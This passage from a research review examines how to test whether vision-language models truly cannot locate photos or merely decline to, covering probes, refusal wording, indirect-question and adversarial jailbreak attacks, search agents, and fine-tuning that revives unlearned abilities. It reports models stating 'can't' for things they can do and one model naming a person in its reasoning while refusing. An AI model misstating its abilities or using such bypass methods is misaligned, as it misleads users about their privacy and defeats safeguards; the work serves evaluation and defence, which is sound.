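If the model won't choose, or seems to choose at random, a tester with access to its weights can look for the location in its internal features. The tester runs the model on photos from known countries and saves its features before it starts to write. The tester then trains a probe to predict the country from the features of some photos and scores it on the rest. All photos of the same street must go into either the training set or the test set, or the probe may simply recognise the street.

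The labels have to be places, not levels of disclosure as in Chen and colleagues' probe.

Where the tester takes the features from also matters. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), which tries to separate errors of vision from errors of knowledge, takes features from several middle and late layers of the language model, at the last image token and at the end of the prompt. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares the vision encoder, the projection into the language model, and the language model itself, which can help show where information disappears.

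If refusal training changes only the language model, a probe on the encoder is useless as a test. The encoder is the same before and after training, so the probe will find the same amount of location information both times, as studies of general-purpose encoders suggest. The tester should probe the language model, with the location question in the prompt, because Locatelli and colleagues found that the prompt affects how much of this information survives.

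The probe's error measure also matters. Locatelli and colleagues fitted their probe to latitude and longitude in degrees, but they note that distance along the Earth's surface measures geographic error better. Longitudes of 179° and −179° differ numerically by 358°, but they are only 2° apart on the globe. A probe that predicts the country avoids this problem.

#### What the probe itself learns

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a check for language models in which each word gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. One probe for parts of speech was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. The difference, here 26 points, is called selectivity, and a low value means the real score is not very informative.

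For photos, the tester could assign each town a random country, train the probe on these labels, and score it on new photos of the same towns. If the probe still did well, it would be recognising individual towns, and its score on the real countries might partly come from recognising towns too.

This control is imperfect because its scores can depend on the model's features as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on a random task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model. A model that is good at geolocation probably has features that distinguish towns well, which would make the random labels easier to learn. The tester should therefore also train the probe on the features of an untrained copy of the model.

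A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the location. If all the photos from Portugal come from one photographer, the probe could be detecting that photographer's camera. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark, compares them with the best classifier that can be built from superficial differences between the two sets of test items. For geolocation, this baseline could use image size, brightness and compression. A probe that does no better than the baseline does not show that the model knows anything about places.

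#### When the probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. If a linear probe fails, this shows only that a linear formula can't recover the location from the chosen features. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* describes a case where a more complex probe on separate image patches could tell whether two patches belonged to the same object, although other readouts have difficulty recovering such information. Similarly, averaging the features of the whole balcony photo could obscure the information in the few patches that contain "elaria".

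The tester can at least check that the probe works. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports probes that did poorly on images to which a VLM's answers were insensitive. The same probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on a matched set of other images, so they were capable of the task. For a restricted geolocator, the natural check is to run the probe on the model from before the restriction. If the probe finds the country there but not in the restricted model, the restriction has changed something. If it finds the country in neither, the test gives no information about the restriction.

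#### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that probes can learn to predict properties irrelevant to the model's task. The features might therefore contain information about Portugal that the model can't turn into an answer.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's representations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The tester subtracts the direction that the probe relies on, as in linear concept erasure, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer detect the property. If the invented model's multiple-choice score fell from 82% to 30% after this, but only to 80% after removing the same number of random directions, the model was probably using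 the erased information. The comparison with random directions is needed because any large edit can harm a model.

Measuring the change in refusals would not show whether the model had inferred the place, because a model that refuses every location question will keep refusing after the edit either way.

Another test, activation patching, transfers information between photos. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tester copies the relevant part of the features from one input into the model's run on another and checks whether the answer changes. Locatelli and colleagues used this kind of test in their Step Pyramid experiment. Amnesic probing has the same difficulty as removal, because it assumes that an edit can erase the chosen property without erasing much else.

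The choice of layer can also make the test result misleading. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tracked three VLMs on 12 benchmarks and found that evidence for the correct answer could be read from the intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers. A tester who edits only a middle layer and sees no change should repeat the edit in a later layer before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.

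Location information that an open-weight model doesn't use can still be a privacy risk, because anyone who downloads the model can train a probe to estimate locations from it. Locatelli and colleagues raise this concern about their own method, though only for approximate locations. But if the information comes from a public encoder such as CLIP, an attacker could get it from the encoder anyway.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

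Some models show their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning about the balcony photo names Lisbon and the answer says there isn't enough information to tell, the model inferred a location and withheld it. The tester should repeat the test with many photos and count how often the place named in the reasoning is correct, since a model may list several guesses and be right about one by chance.

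Reasoning that doesn't name a place is much weaker evidence that the model couldn't infer one. A model can infer something without writing it down, and companies may show users only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, lists hidden reasoning among the information a model may have to keep private.

A small, informal test from 2026 offers an analogy, though it involved naming people rather than locating photos. A user showed Claude Opus 4.6 photos of five public figures and asked who they were, often pressing the model after it refused. In two cases, the visible summary of the model's reasoning contained the name, but the model refused to give it in its answer. In a third, the model named the person. The last two photos contained few clues besides the person, and the model refused without any name appearing in its reasoning.

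The user concluded that the model relied more on context, such as tattoos or conference signs, than on faces. The test shows that a refusal and a correct inference can occur in the same reply, but it can't establish how common this is, because it used only five photos and one model, had no control group, and included a search tool that sometimes contributed. For the two photos without names, it is unclear whether the model didn't recognise the people or recognised them but didn't write their names down.

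### The model's account of its limits

The same user asked the model whether its refusals were due to policy or ability, and its explanation kept changing. In one conversation, it first claimed it could not recognise any face, then said the reason was policy, not a lack of ability. For another photo, it again cited a lack of ability.

A model produces such statements the same way it produces any other output. It may have learned them from documentation or from examples of refusals, and it can also adapt them to what the user seems to expect. They may not reflect any check of what the model can do. If a model says that it can't locate the balcony, a tester should try to explain that reply rather than count it as a test result.

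### When a model fails every test

Suppose a restricted model scores exactly 25% on 1,000 four-way questions, a probe finds nothing, and the model's reasoning contains no place names. These results are better evidence of inability than a refusal is, but they don't prove it.

Part of the reason is the margin of error, which is about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. By the earlier formula, a model that answered honestly could still know the country for about 3.6% of the photos, or 36 of them. The model might also do better on other photos, or with more time to reason or a search tool.

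The results may also share a cause. A model trained to act as if it can't locate photos could refuse, choose multiple-choice letters at random and leave place names out of its reasoning. Failing all three behavioural tests would then be little more evidence of inability than failing one. The probe depends less on the model's behaviour, but it covers only the layers and kinds of readout that the tester tried. Even if the model fails every test, retraining might still restore the ability.

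A developer can therefore report that the model showed no knowledge of the country in certain photos under certain tests, which is a much weaker claim than that the model cannot geolocate photos.

### Saying "will not" when that is the truth

The wording of a refusal matters most to someone who relies on it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a photo of her balcony reveals where she lives. If it replies "There isn't enough here to tell" because its developer has told it not to give locations, she may post the photo, believing strangers can't use it to find her. The reply "I don't give locations for photos of homes" would not mislead her like this.

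Companies' published guidance only partly supports this distinction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping", though Claude need not explain why. It also says Claude should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying it is doing its best. A model that infers Lisbon but presents "southern Europe" as its best guess would break this rule.

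OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the assistant should refuse rather than lie when someone asks about confidential instructions. But its examples use "can't" for things the model could do. When a developer has allowed only metric units, for instance, the recommended reply begins "I can't answer in miles". Another example prefers "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" to "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that", because the second might sound judgmental. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly a target, so these examples don't establish how OpenAI's models word refusals today.

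In everyday English, "can't" often means "am not allowed to", and a user who asks for explicit content will probably understand it that way. With photos, "can't" is more misleading because a user could plausibly believe that the model is unable to infer the location. "I don't share locations for photos like this" avoids both the false claim and the harsh tone.

Documentation can also blur the distinction. AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, written for Amazon's Nova models, says both that they "do not support the capability" to identify people in images and that they "will refuse" to do so. A customer can't tell from this whether the models are unable to name people. Anthropic's image documentation was somewhat clearer. It said that Claude "cannot be used to identify" people and "will refuse to do so", which describes a restriction on use, though "cannot" is still somewhat ambiguous.

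A developer who has restricted only a model's answers about photo locations should write in the documentation that the model "will not state" locations. The developer should write "cannot infer" only if tests support that claim. Either description should specify the granularity. "Will not state a location more precise than a country; ability to infer one not tested" is less reassuring than "does not support geolocation", but a buyer can act on it.

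If a model says "I won't say" only when it has inferred a photo's location and "I can't tell" when it hasn't, a stalker can use these accurate answers to learn which photos are worth pursuing. The developer can avoid this by basing refusals on the kind of photo or request, so that the model says "I don't share locations for photos of homes" whether or not it has inferred the location.

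## What indirect questions recover

A user who can't get a photo's location by asking for it directly can ask other questions and infer the location from the answers. This succeeds in two ways, depending on whether the user or the model supplies the knowledge of places.

### Two routes to the location

In the first route, the model has inferred the place and reveals it through a related answer. A model that declines to say where the balcony is might still recommend a nearby museum in Lisbon. In the second route, the model only describes cues. It translates the sign, names the tree and describes the number plate, and a person, a search engine or another model works out where all three occur together.

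A tester can usually tell the routes apart by checking whether the answer depends on a guess about the place. The museum isn't visible in the photo, so the model must have used its guess at the city to recommend it. Identifying the tree as a jacaranda requires knowledge of trees, but not of where the photo was taken.

A model that is only restricted from stating a photo's location can still answer questions that depend on the location, and it can still describe visual cues that a user could match to a place. Deleting the model's knowledge of places prevents the first if the deletion works, since a model that can't infer that a photo shows Lisbon can't recommend Lisbon's museums. Users could still identify the place from the described cues, because the links between cues and places are available elsewhere.

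Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, built an attack that first lists the clues in a photo, then reasons from them in a separate stage, starting with a broad region and ending with a location. They tested it on 525 outdoor photos, after removing famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location away. With Gemini-3-Flash, the attack placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0% and 48.4%.

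One model can describe a photo and another can infer the location from that description, so a model's refusal to reason about places doesn't protect a photo the model is willing to describe. But these percentages are for the whole attack, and they don't measure how well someone who never saw the photo could locate it from a list of clues.

### Four harmless answers about the balcony

Suppose the balcony could be in any of 1,000,000 equally likely areas, and a model that never names places answers four questions about the photo. The shares in this table are invented.

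| Answer | Areas it keeps | Areas left |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is in Portuguese | 1 in 16 | 62,500 |
| The plate has a blue strip on its left | 1 in 2 | 31,250 |
| The tree is a jacaranda | 1 in 10 | 3,125 |
| The building opposite has a tiled front | 1 in 20 | about 156 |

In one line, this is

1,000,000 × 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/20 ≈ 156.

None of the answers names a place, but together they leave a list short enough for one person to check by hand.

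Multiplying the shares like this is correct only if the cues are independent, which means that each answer keeps the same share of the remaining areas as it would of all areas. In general, the number of areas left after answers a₁ to a₄ is

N × P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × P(a₄ | a₁, a₂, a₃),

where N is the number of areas at the start and each P is the share that an answer keeps, given the answers before it.

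Cues from the same place tend to overlap. Tiled fronts may be rare worldwide but common in Portugal, so someone who already knows the sign is in Portuguese learns less from the tiles. If 1 in 4 of the areas left after reading the sign have jacarandas, and 1 in 2 of those have tiled fronts, about 3,900 areas remain, 25 times as many as in the earlier calculation.

Some clues narrow the location more in combination than they would separately. In this example, the blue strip alone rules out half of all areas, but after a Portuguese sign it could rule out most of the remaining ones, because it counts against Brazil.

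The list also depends on the answers being right. If each of the four answers is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If any answer is wrong, the user may have ruled out the area that contains the balcony.

### Follow-up questions and pressure

Yang and colleagues tested how well models withhold locations when the user persists. Besides asking a single direct question about their VLM-GeoPrivacy photos, they added a step-by-step condition and an adversarial one. In the step-by-step condition, they asked follow-up questions to get a more and more precise location. In the adversarial condition, they used instructions designed to override the model's refusals, placed partly in a second image.

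| Model | Over-disclosed: direct | Step by step | Adversarial | Within 25 km: direct | Step by step | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 57.5% | 61.1% | 43.2% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 60.4% | 10.6% | 37.7% | 51.7% | 13.1% |
| o4-mini | 47.6% | 59.9% | 31.6% | 37.1% | 40.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0% | 56.1% | 60.6% | 37.4% | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 51.3% | 60.6% | 24.2% | 36.8% | 40.9% |
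| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 49.2% | 58.1% | 39.3% | 41.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 47.5% | 60.2% | 37.5% | 42.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34.0% | 35.1% | 56.9% | 15.3% | 33.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 18.1% | 9.6% | 12.9% | 12.8% | 9.0% |

A model can over-disclose on only about 60% of these photos, because the annotators allowed an exact location for the rest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini therefore answered too precisely on nearly every photo where they could.

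Over-disclosure includes wrong answers, so the accuracy columns are a better measure of what an attacker gains. With step-by-step questions, o3 placed another 14 in 100 photos within 25 km. It could evidently work out these locations but hadn't given them when asked directly. Some of the gain may instead come from the follow-up questions, which invited guesses, and the prompt, which encouraged the model to reason. The gains were smaller at street level. GPT-5 placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km when asked directly and 31.4% when asked step by step.

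A model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another. On photos that warranted no location, o3 named at least a country 72.0% of the time when asked directly. This fell to 19.3% under adversarial prompts, perhaps because o3 recognised them as an attack, but rose to 99.2% under the polite step-by-step questions. A developer who tested only the adversarial prompts would have thought o3 was one of the safest models.

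Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent, but step-by-step questions still increased how often it named a place for photos that warranted none, from 20.4% to 37.7%. It also gave less detail than the annotators allowed on 32.5% to 42.2% of photos, depending on the condition.

All these questions still ask for the location itself, so they test how firmly a model withholds a place it has inferred, which is the simplest form of the first route. They don't test what someone could learn from descriptions alone.

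### Steering under the same pressure

Chen and colleagues repeated both kinds of questioning with route-and-steer, their October 2026 method that estimates how much detail a photo warrants and adjusts the model's hidden states to match. Their step-by-step condition allowed up to four requests per photo, but the model never saw the earlier ones, so it was not a real conversation. These are the over-disclosure rates for Qwen3.5-4B:

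| Method | Direct | Step by step | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 43.6% | 53.5% | 59.3% |
| Policy in the system prompt | 41.7% | 50.6% | 59.7% |
| Same push for every photo | 34.7% | 45.7% | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.2% | 35.8% | 54.7% |
| Route-and-steer | 30.7% | 39.9% | 60.5% |
| Route-and-steer, router refitted | 20.8% | 20.7% | 44.9% |

For 147 of the 243 photos in this test set (60.5%), the appropriate answer was less specific than an exact location. Under adversarial prompts, route-and-steer therefore failed on nearly every photo where it could fail. Fine-tuning, which had looked far better than the other methods on direct questions, lost most of its advantage.

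The router, which estimates the warranted level, was probably a large part of the problem. Chen and colleagues had fitted it to hidden states produced by one ordinary question, and a different prompt changes those states. If the router then wrongly classifies a photo as warranting an exact location, the method pushes the model to say more. Under step-by-step questions, steering raised over-disclosure on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 56.4%, from 30.9% without treatment.

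Refitting the router on all three kinds of prompt reduced that 56.4% to 33.3%. It also helped Qwen3.5-4B (last row of the table), but the model then withheld too much on 32.2% of photos in the step-by-step condition, up from 5.3%. The refitting used the same attack templates as the test, though with different photos, so these results don't show how the router would handle an unfamiliar attack.

Results on the other models varied, and the restrictions that held up under adversarial prompts did so mostly by making the model give very little detail. Llama-3.2-11B with fine-tuning over-disclosed on 7.1% of photos under these prompts but gave too little detail on 49.5%. InstructBLIP with route-and-steer over-disclosed on 4.2% and gave too little detail on 66.7%.

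### What search tools add

*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for geolocation, meaning a model that can choose and use tools over several steps. The agent rates how difficult a photo is, chooses among tools such as cropping and reverse image search, and tries again if its answer is incomplete. The paper compares it with o3 on its own, using 1,000 Flickr photos.

Reverse image search comes closest in the study to the second route. A search engine finds similar pictures, and the web pages containing them supply place names the model may never have learned. Deleting place knowledge from the model would not affect these pages.

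| Difficulty | Right country: o3 | Right country: agent | "Unknown": o3 | "Unknown": agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (269 photos) | 74.0% | 77.3% | 21.9% | 18.6% |
| Moderate (281) | 60.1% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 26.3% |
| Difficult (349) | 35.5% | 40.1% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| Very difficult (97) | 25.8% | 28.9% | 55.7% | 28.9% |

The remaining four photos were extremely difficult, and neither system placed any of them. Over the whole set, the agent answered for about 125 more photos than o3 but named the right country for only about 21 more. The tools therefore mostly replaced "unknown" with wrong answers.

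Search can also lower accuracy. On moderate photos, adding only reverse image search reduced o3's country accuracy from 60.1% to 50.9%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to similar-looking pictures of other places. On difficult photos, it raised city accuracy slightly, from 9.7% to 12.3%. However, o3 is no longer a leading model, and the study didn't test a model with its place knowledge removed. Such a model might gain more from search because it would have less knowledge to rely on.

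The agent still depended on a model that would answer. Adding a visible watermark prohibiting geolocation raised the share of "unknown" answers from 33% to 94% for o3 and from 21% to 84% for the agent. The watermark didn't hide any cues, so it was an output-level restriction applied by whoever posted the photo. It would do nothing against a person who looked through the search results without a model.

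### Related questions to unlearned models

If unlearning only partly removes place knowledge, the first route can still work. Nobody appears to have measured this for photos, but Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied a similar problem in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using four text-only models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They made the models unlearn facts about Harry Potter or about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, then tested whether the other things named in a question predicted which facts would leak.

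Shah and colleagues built a network for each subject that links names appearing together in the same chapter or Wikipedia article. A question scores higher if it names more things and if those things are closer to the subject's central figures in the network. They call this score entanglement, but it measures how connected the named things are, not whether a developer can remove one ability without harming another.

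Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning, the results depended on the method. One method retrains the model to give generic text in place of the facts. The other combines gradient ascent on the facts with a penalty for changing the model's other answers.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the connections caused the difference by rewording questions to name more or fewer connected things while asking for the same fact.

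| Unlearning method | Correlation after unlearning | Correct after naming more | Correct after naming fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic replacement text | +0.16 to +0.33 | 11% → 69% | 74% → 12% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 | 13% → 4% | 37% → 62% |

Mentioning related things brought back many facts after the first method, but after the second, gradient ascent, it made them less likely to return, and the models more often made something up. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent comes closer to real erasure because it disrupts the connections themselves. But simpler wording raised correct answers from 37% to 62%, so the models can't have lost all of those facts. The rewording may also have done more than change the connections, since an extra name can itself be a hint.

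These were facts about named people and characters, so the percentages don't apply to VLMs. But by analogy, the balcony photo is a highly connected question, because the sign, the plate and the tree all relate to Portugal. A model that had unlearned geolocation by the first method might leak most on photos like this one, while one that had unlearned it by the second might leak more on photos with few related clues. Developers testing an unlearned model should therefore include both kinds of photo and ask about each with and without related details in the question.

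### How much a rule has to block

A developer could respond by forbidding every answer that helps reveal the location. For the first route, this rule would have fairly few drawbacks, because it would block answers that depend on the model's guess about the place, such as the nearby museum, but still allow descriptions. The main difficulty is recognising these answers, since a checker has to know that the museum is in Lisbon.

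Closing the second route would sacrifice much more of the model's usefulness. All four answers about the balcony narrow the location, so the rule would have to stop the model from translating the sign and naming the tree. The model then couldn't help a traveller read a menu or a gardener identify a plant. Erasing location from a model's features would cause the same kind of loss, according to the entanglement argument, and the loss occurs here because the permitted answers determine the location. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a general proof that any defence which limits how much forbidden information the permitted answers reveal also makes a model less useful.

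A developer can make the model refuse fewer innocent questions by judging whole conversations instead of single answers. Suppose a rule requires at least 10,000 of the million areas to remain possible. With the first set of invented shares, the model could translate the sign and describe the plate, which leaves 31,250 areas, but it would then have to refuse to name the tree. A user who asked only about the tree would get an answer, as would most people with one innocent question.

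This works only if the rule is applied to all the questions together, and a user can start a new conversation, open another account or identify the tree in a plant app. The system must also estimate how much each answer narrows the location, which requires knowledge of places. A developer who deleted that knowledge from the model would still need to keep it in the checker.

A model could also discuss a photo's location but limit how precise its answers are. Shi and colleagues found that broad features of a scene mainly help with the approximate location, while precise guesses rely disproportionately on small, distinctive local details. A model could therefore discuss the climate, the language and the trees but not the pattern of the tiles. In the balcony example, withholding only the answer about the tiles leaves 3,125 areas instead of 156.

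Shi and colleagues' defence for photos gives this some support. It keeps the broad scene but changes a few small clues to suggest a different place. The share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. A model that only left the same clues out of its answers would probably protect less, because leaving them out doesn't point the attacker to the wrong place. Signs remain an exception because people want them translated in full, and for a photo of a protester, even naming the city may reveal too much.

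A more modest aim is to make locating photos slower and more expensive rather than impossible. Shi and colleagues' attack cost about 17 cents per photo with Gemini-3-Flash and 12 cents with GPT-5-mini. If a restriction forced an attacker to check 156 areas by hand at a minute each, one photo would take more than two and a half hours. That would make searching thousands of strangers' photos impractical, but it would hardly stop someone obsessed with one person.

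An attacker who meets a refusal may switch to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so the extra effort is also limited by how hard the easiest alternative is to use. A developer who claims that a restriction makes an attack harder should measure the time and money the attack takes with other available tools, not only with the restricted model.

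## What fine-tuning brings back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, which shows the difference between the two restrictions more clearly than questioning does. A model that merely declines to place the balcony photo still links the sign, the plate and the jacaranda to Lisbon, so an attacker only has to train it to stop declining. If a developer has actually removed those links, the attacker has to teach them again, which takes more examples and more computing.

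*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically puts only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. The abilities seem to have changed, but a little more training on a relevant task revives them. On that account, further fine-tuning could undo both refusal training and much of what researchers call unlearning.

### Who can retrain a model

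If a model's weights are open, an attacker needs only suitable hardware and training photos to retrain it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, customers can retrain it only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Customers then upload examples and the developer runs the training, so the developer can check the examples beforehand and the retrained model afterwards. People who only use a chatbot can't retrain it.

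Fine-tuning can also undo a restriction by accident. A travel company might fine-tune a model on its captioned holiday photos to get better brochure text, and end up with a model that names the beach in anyone's snapshot.

### A recovery test with a control

A fair test needs three models: the original from before the restriction, the restricted one, and a control that never had the knowledge. The tester fine-tunes all three on the same photos, labelled with their locations, and then scores them on photos from places that don't appear in that data. The result is

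recovered share = (restricted − control) / (original − control),

where all three scores come from after the fine-tuning. A share of 1 means that the restricted model did as well as the original, and a share of 0 means that it did no better than the control.

Suppose the original then names the right country for 60% of the new photos, the restricted model for 50% and the control for 12%. These figures are invented. The recovered share is

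(50 − 12) / (60 − 12) = 38/48 ≈ 79%.

If the restricted model had refused every photo before this training, the tester could conclude that the restriction had mostly hidden the ability.

The control is there because geolocation is a skill that carries over from one place to another, whereas learning one stranger's birthday doesn't help anyone guess another's. A model trained on photos of Porto learns what Portuguese number plates look like, which helps it place a street in Lisbon. Some of the restricted model's 50% therefore comes from new learning, and the control's 12% is an estimate of how much.

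Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a similar test for facts. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then asked about others that nobody could work out from the first set. When they gave the same training to a model that had never seen any of the randomly generated birthdays used as facts, its accuracy on the remaining birthdays was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so learning some birthdays helped very little with the others.

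Deeb and Roger calculate the recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's score by the original's, without subtracting a control. With the invented figures, the rate would be 50/60, or 83%, which is close to the 79% found by subtracting the control. But by their measure, the control would also have "recovered" 20% of an ability it never had. They say that their method doesn't cover skills such as coding, because a skill is hard to divide into parts that don't help with one another.

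Subtracting a control's score avoids this problem, but a true control isn't available because nobody can identify all the training material that teaches geolocation. A small model trained on heavily filtered data might do instead, or an older VLM that was always bad at placing photos, though either could also learn more slowly for unrelated reasons. The tester can at least try a range of control scores. In the example, any control score from 5% to 30% would put the recovered share between 82% and 67%, and the conclusion would stand. A restricted model that scored only 20% would be harder to judge, because its share would be 27% with a control at 5% and zero with a control at 20%.

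In experiments on forgetting across text and images, Liu and colleagues used one photo of each thing for unlearning and another for testing, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising the picture. For a recovery test, the tester should keep whole towns out of the training data. Leaving out whole countries would be stricter and should bring the control's score closer to chance.

The recovered share also depends on how much training the models get. After millions of photos, the control would nearly match the original and the formula would divide one small number by another, so it makes more sense to report the share after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 photos. Testers should also try several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. Deeb and Roger did this with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and after a wide search they reached accuracy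 as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### Refusals and unlearned facts

Most of the evidence on recovery comes from text-only models, and much of it concerns hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier work that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo refusals and other safeguards that developers add after the main training. A step is one update of the model's weights.

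Fine-tuning can undo a safeguard without being aimed at it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of forbidden topics, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. Their experiments didn't involve photos, but Chen and colleagues needed only 605 examples to teach Qwen3.5-4B when to withhold a location, and it would be surprising if undoing that took vastly more.

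Unlearning is not much more resistant to fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn the dates of historical events, several academic subjects and hazardous knowledge, using three methods that included RMU and a form of gradient ascent. The unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. They then retrained it on 628 questions about the unlearned material and tested it on 157 others. On those 157, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

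The made-up birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added to the model by fine-tuning, were an exception. Their recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. This gives developers reason to be cautious about the VLM experiments on forgetting fictional people, which had the same design. Knowledge about Lisbon that a model learned during its main training is probably harder to remove permanently.

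An attacker may not need examples of the unlearned material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the text model Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous knowledge, then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs based on public articles. None of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. Another model rated Zephyr-7B's answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Unlearning method | Before | After unlearning | After harmless fine-tuning |
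|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These runs changed only small LoRA adapters, and Hu and colleagues found that unlearning done this way is easier to reverse than unlearning that changes all the weights. The scores also somewhat exaggerate how much knowledge returned. In one published example the unlearned model produced garbled text, so part of the rise may be recovered fluency, and there was no control model that had never had the knowledge.

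A smaller experiment in the same paper tested how closely the fine-tuning text has to be related to what the model forgot. A model had memorised lists of names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", and had then unlearned the pair. Fine-tuning on lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, compared with 20% for lists of women's names and 9% for gibberish. The pair also returned more easily if it had been more frequent in the original training data. By analogy, the link between Portuguese signs and Portugal should return easily because it appears very often in a VLM's training data, while a fact about one back street might not.

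*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It finds that the main cause is syntax, because forget sets tend to repeat the same rigid sentence structures, and that a shared topic plays only a limited role. If so, a customer could unintentionally restore a model's ability to geolocate photos. The forget set would ask "Where was this photo taken?" thousands of times, and the customer might train on questions of much the same form. The paper also reports that breaking up the rigid structure consistently suppresses the return of forgotten material. Varying the wording of the questions and answers would take a developer very little effort, so it is worth trying, though whether it works for photos is unknown.

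### Attempts to make removal last

Leaving the material out of training has given the strongest resistance to fine-tuning so far. O'Brien and colleagues trained text models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added afterwards, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge.

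That is still a modest attack. It took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, since the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle hardly exists for geolocation, because millions of public photos are already labeled with their locations.

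Another reason to doubt that the result carries over is that O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data. Knowledge of a particular street fits that description, unlike knowledge of what Portugal looks like.

Teaching false facts didn't add much either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents rewritten to contain incorrect biology into the training data, and this often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting hints in the test. Whatever the reason, the result isn't encouraging for a developer who hopes to remove a model's knowledge of Lisbon by captioning the photo "a balcony in Oslo".

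Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a method that takes less compute than retraining on filtered data. They started with a text model that had an unwanted ability and trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had never been exposed to it, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on the unwanted material, the copy relearned the ability much faster than the other model learned it. This matters when testing whether a model that doesn't state a photo's location is unable to infer it, because a model can answer just like one that lacks an ability and still need very little training to get it back.

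A new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, relearned about as slowly as the model that had never been exposed. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method with three steps. First they unlearn in the usual way. Then they damage the weights θ by mixing in random noise N,

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β scales the noise. Finally they train the damaged model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. A larger α makes the removal last longer but takes more computing to repair.

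At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering while using 60% to 80% of the computing that full retraining needs. Those tests used small models built for the purpose, and the unwanted abilities were reading Korean and doing multiplication and division. These are skills, so the result is more relevant to geolocation than most work on forgetting facts. On Gemma-2-2B, a public text model, the method also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attributed this to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

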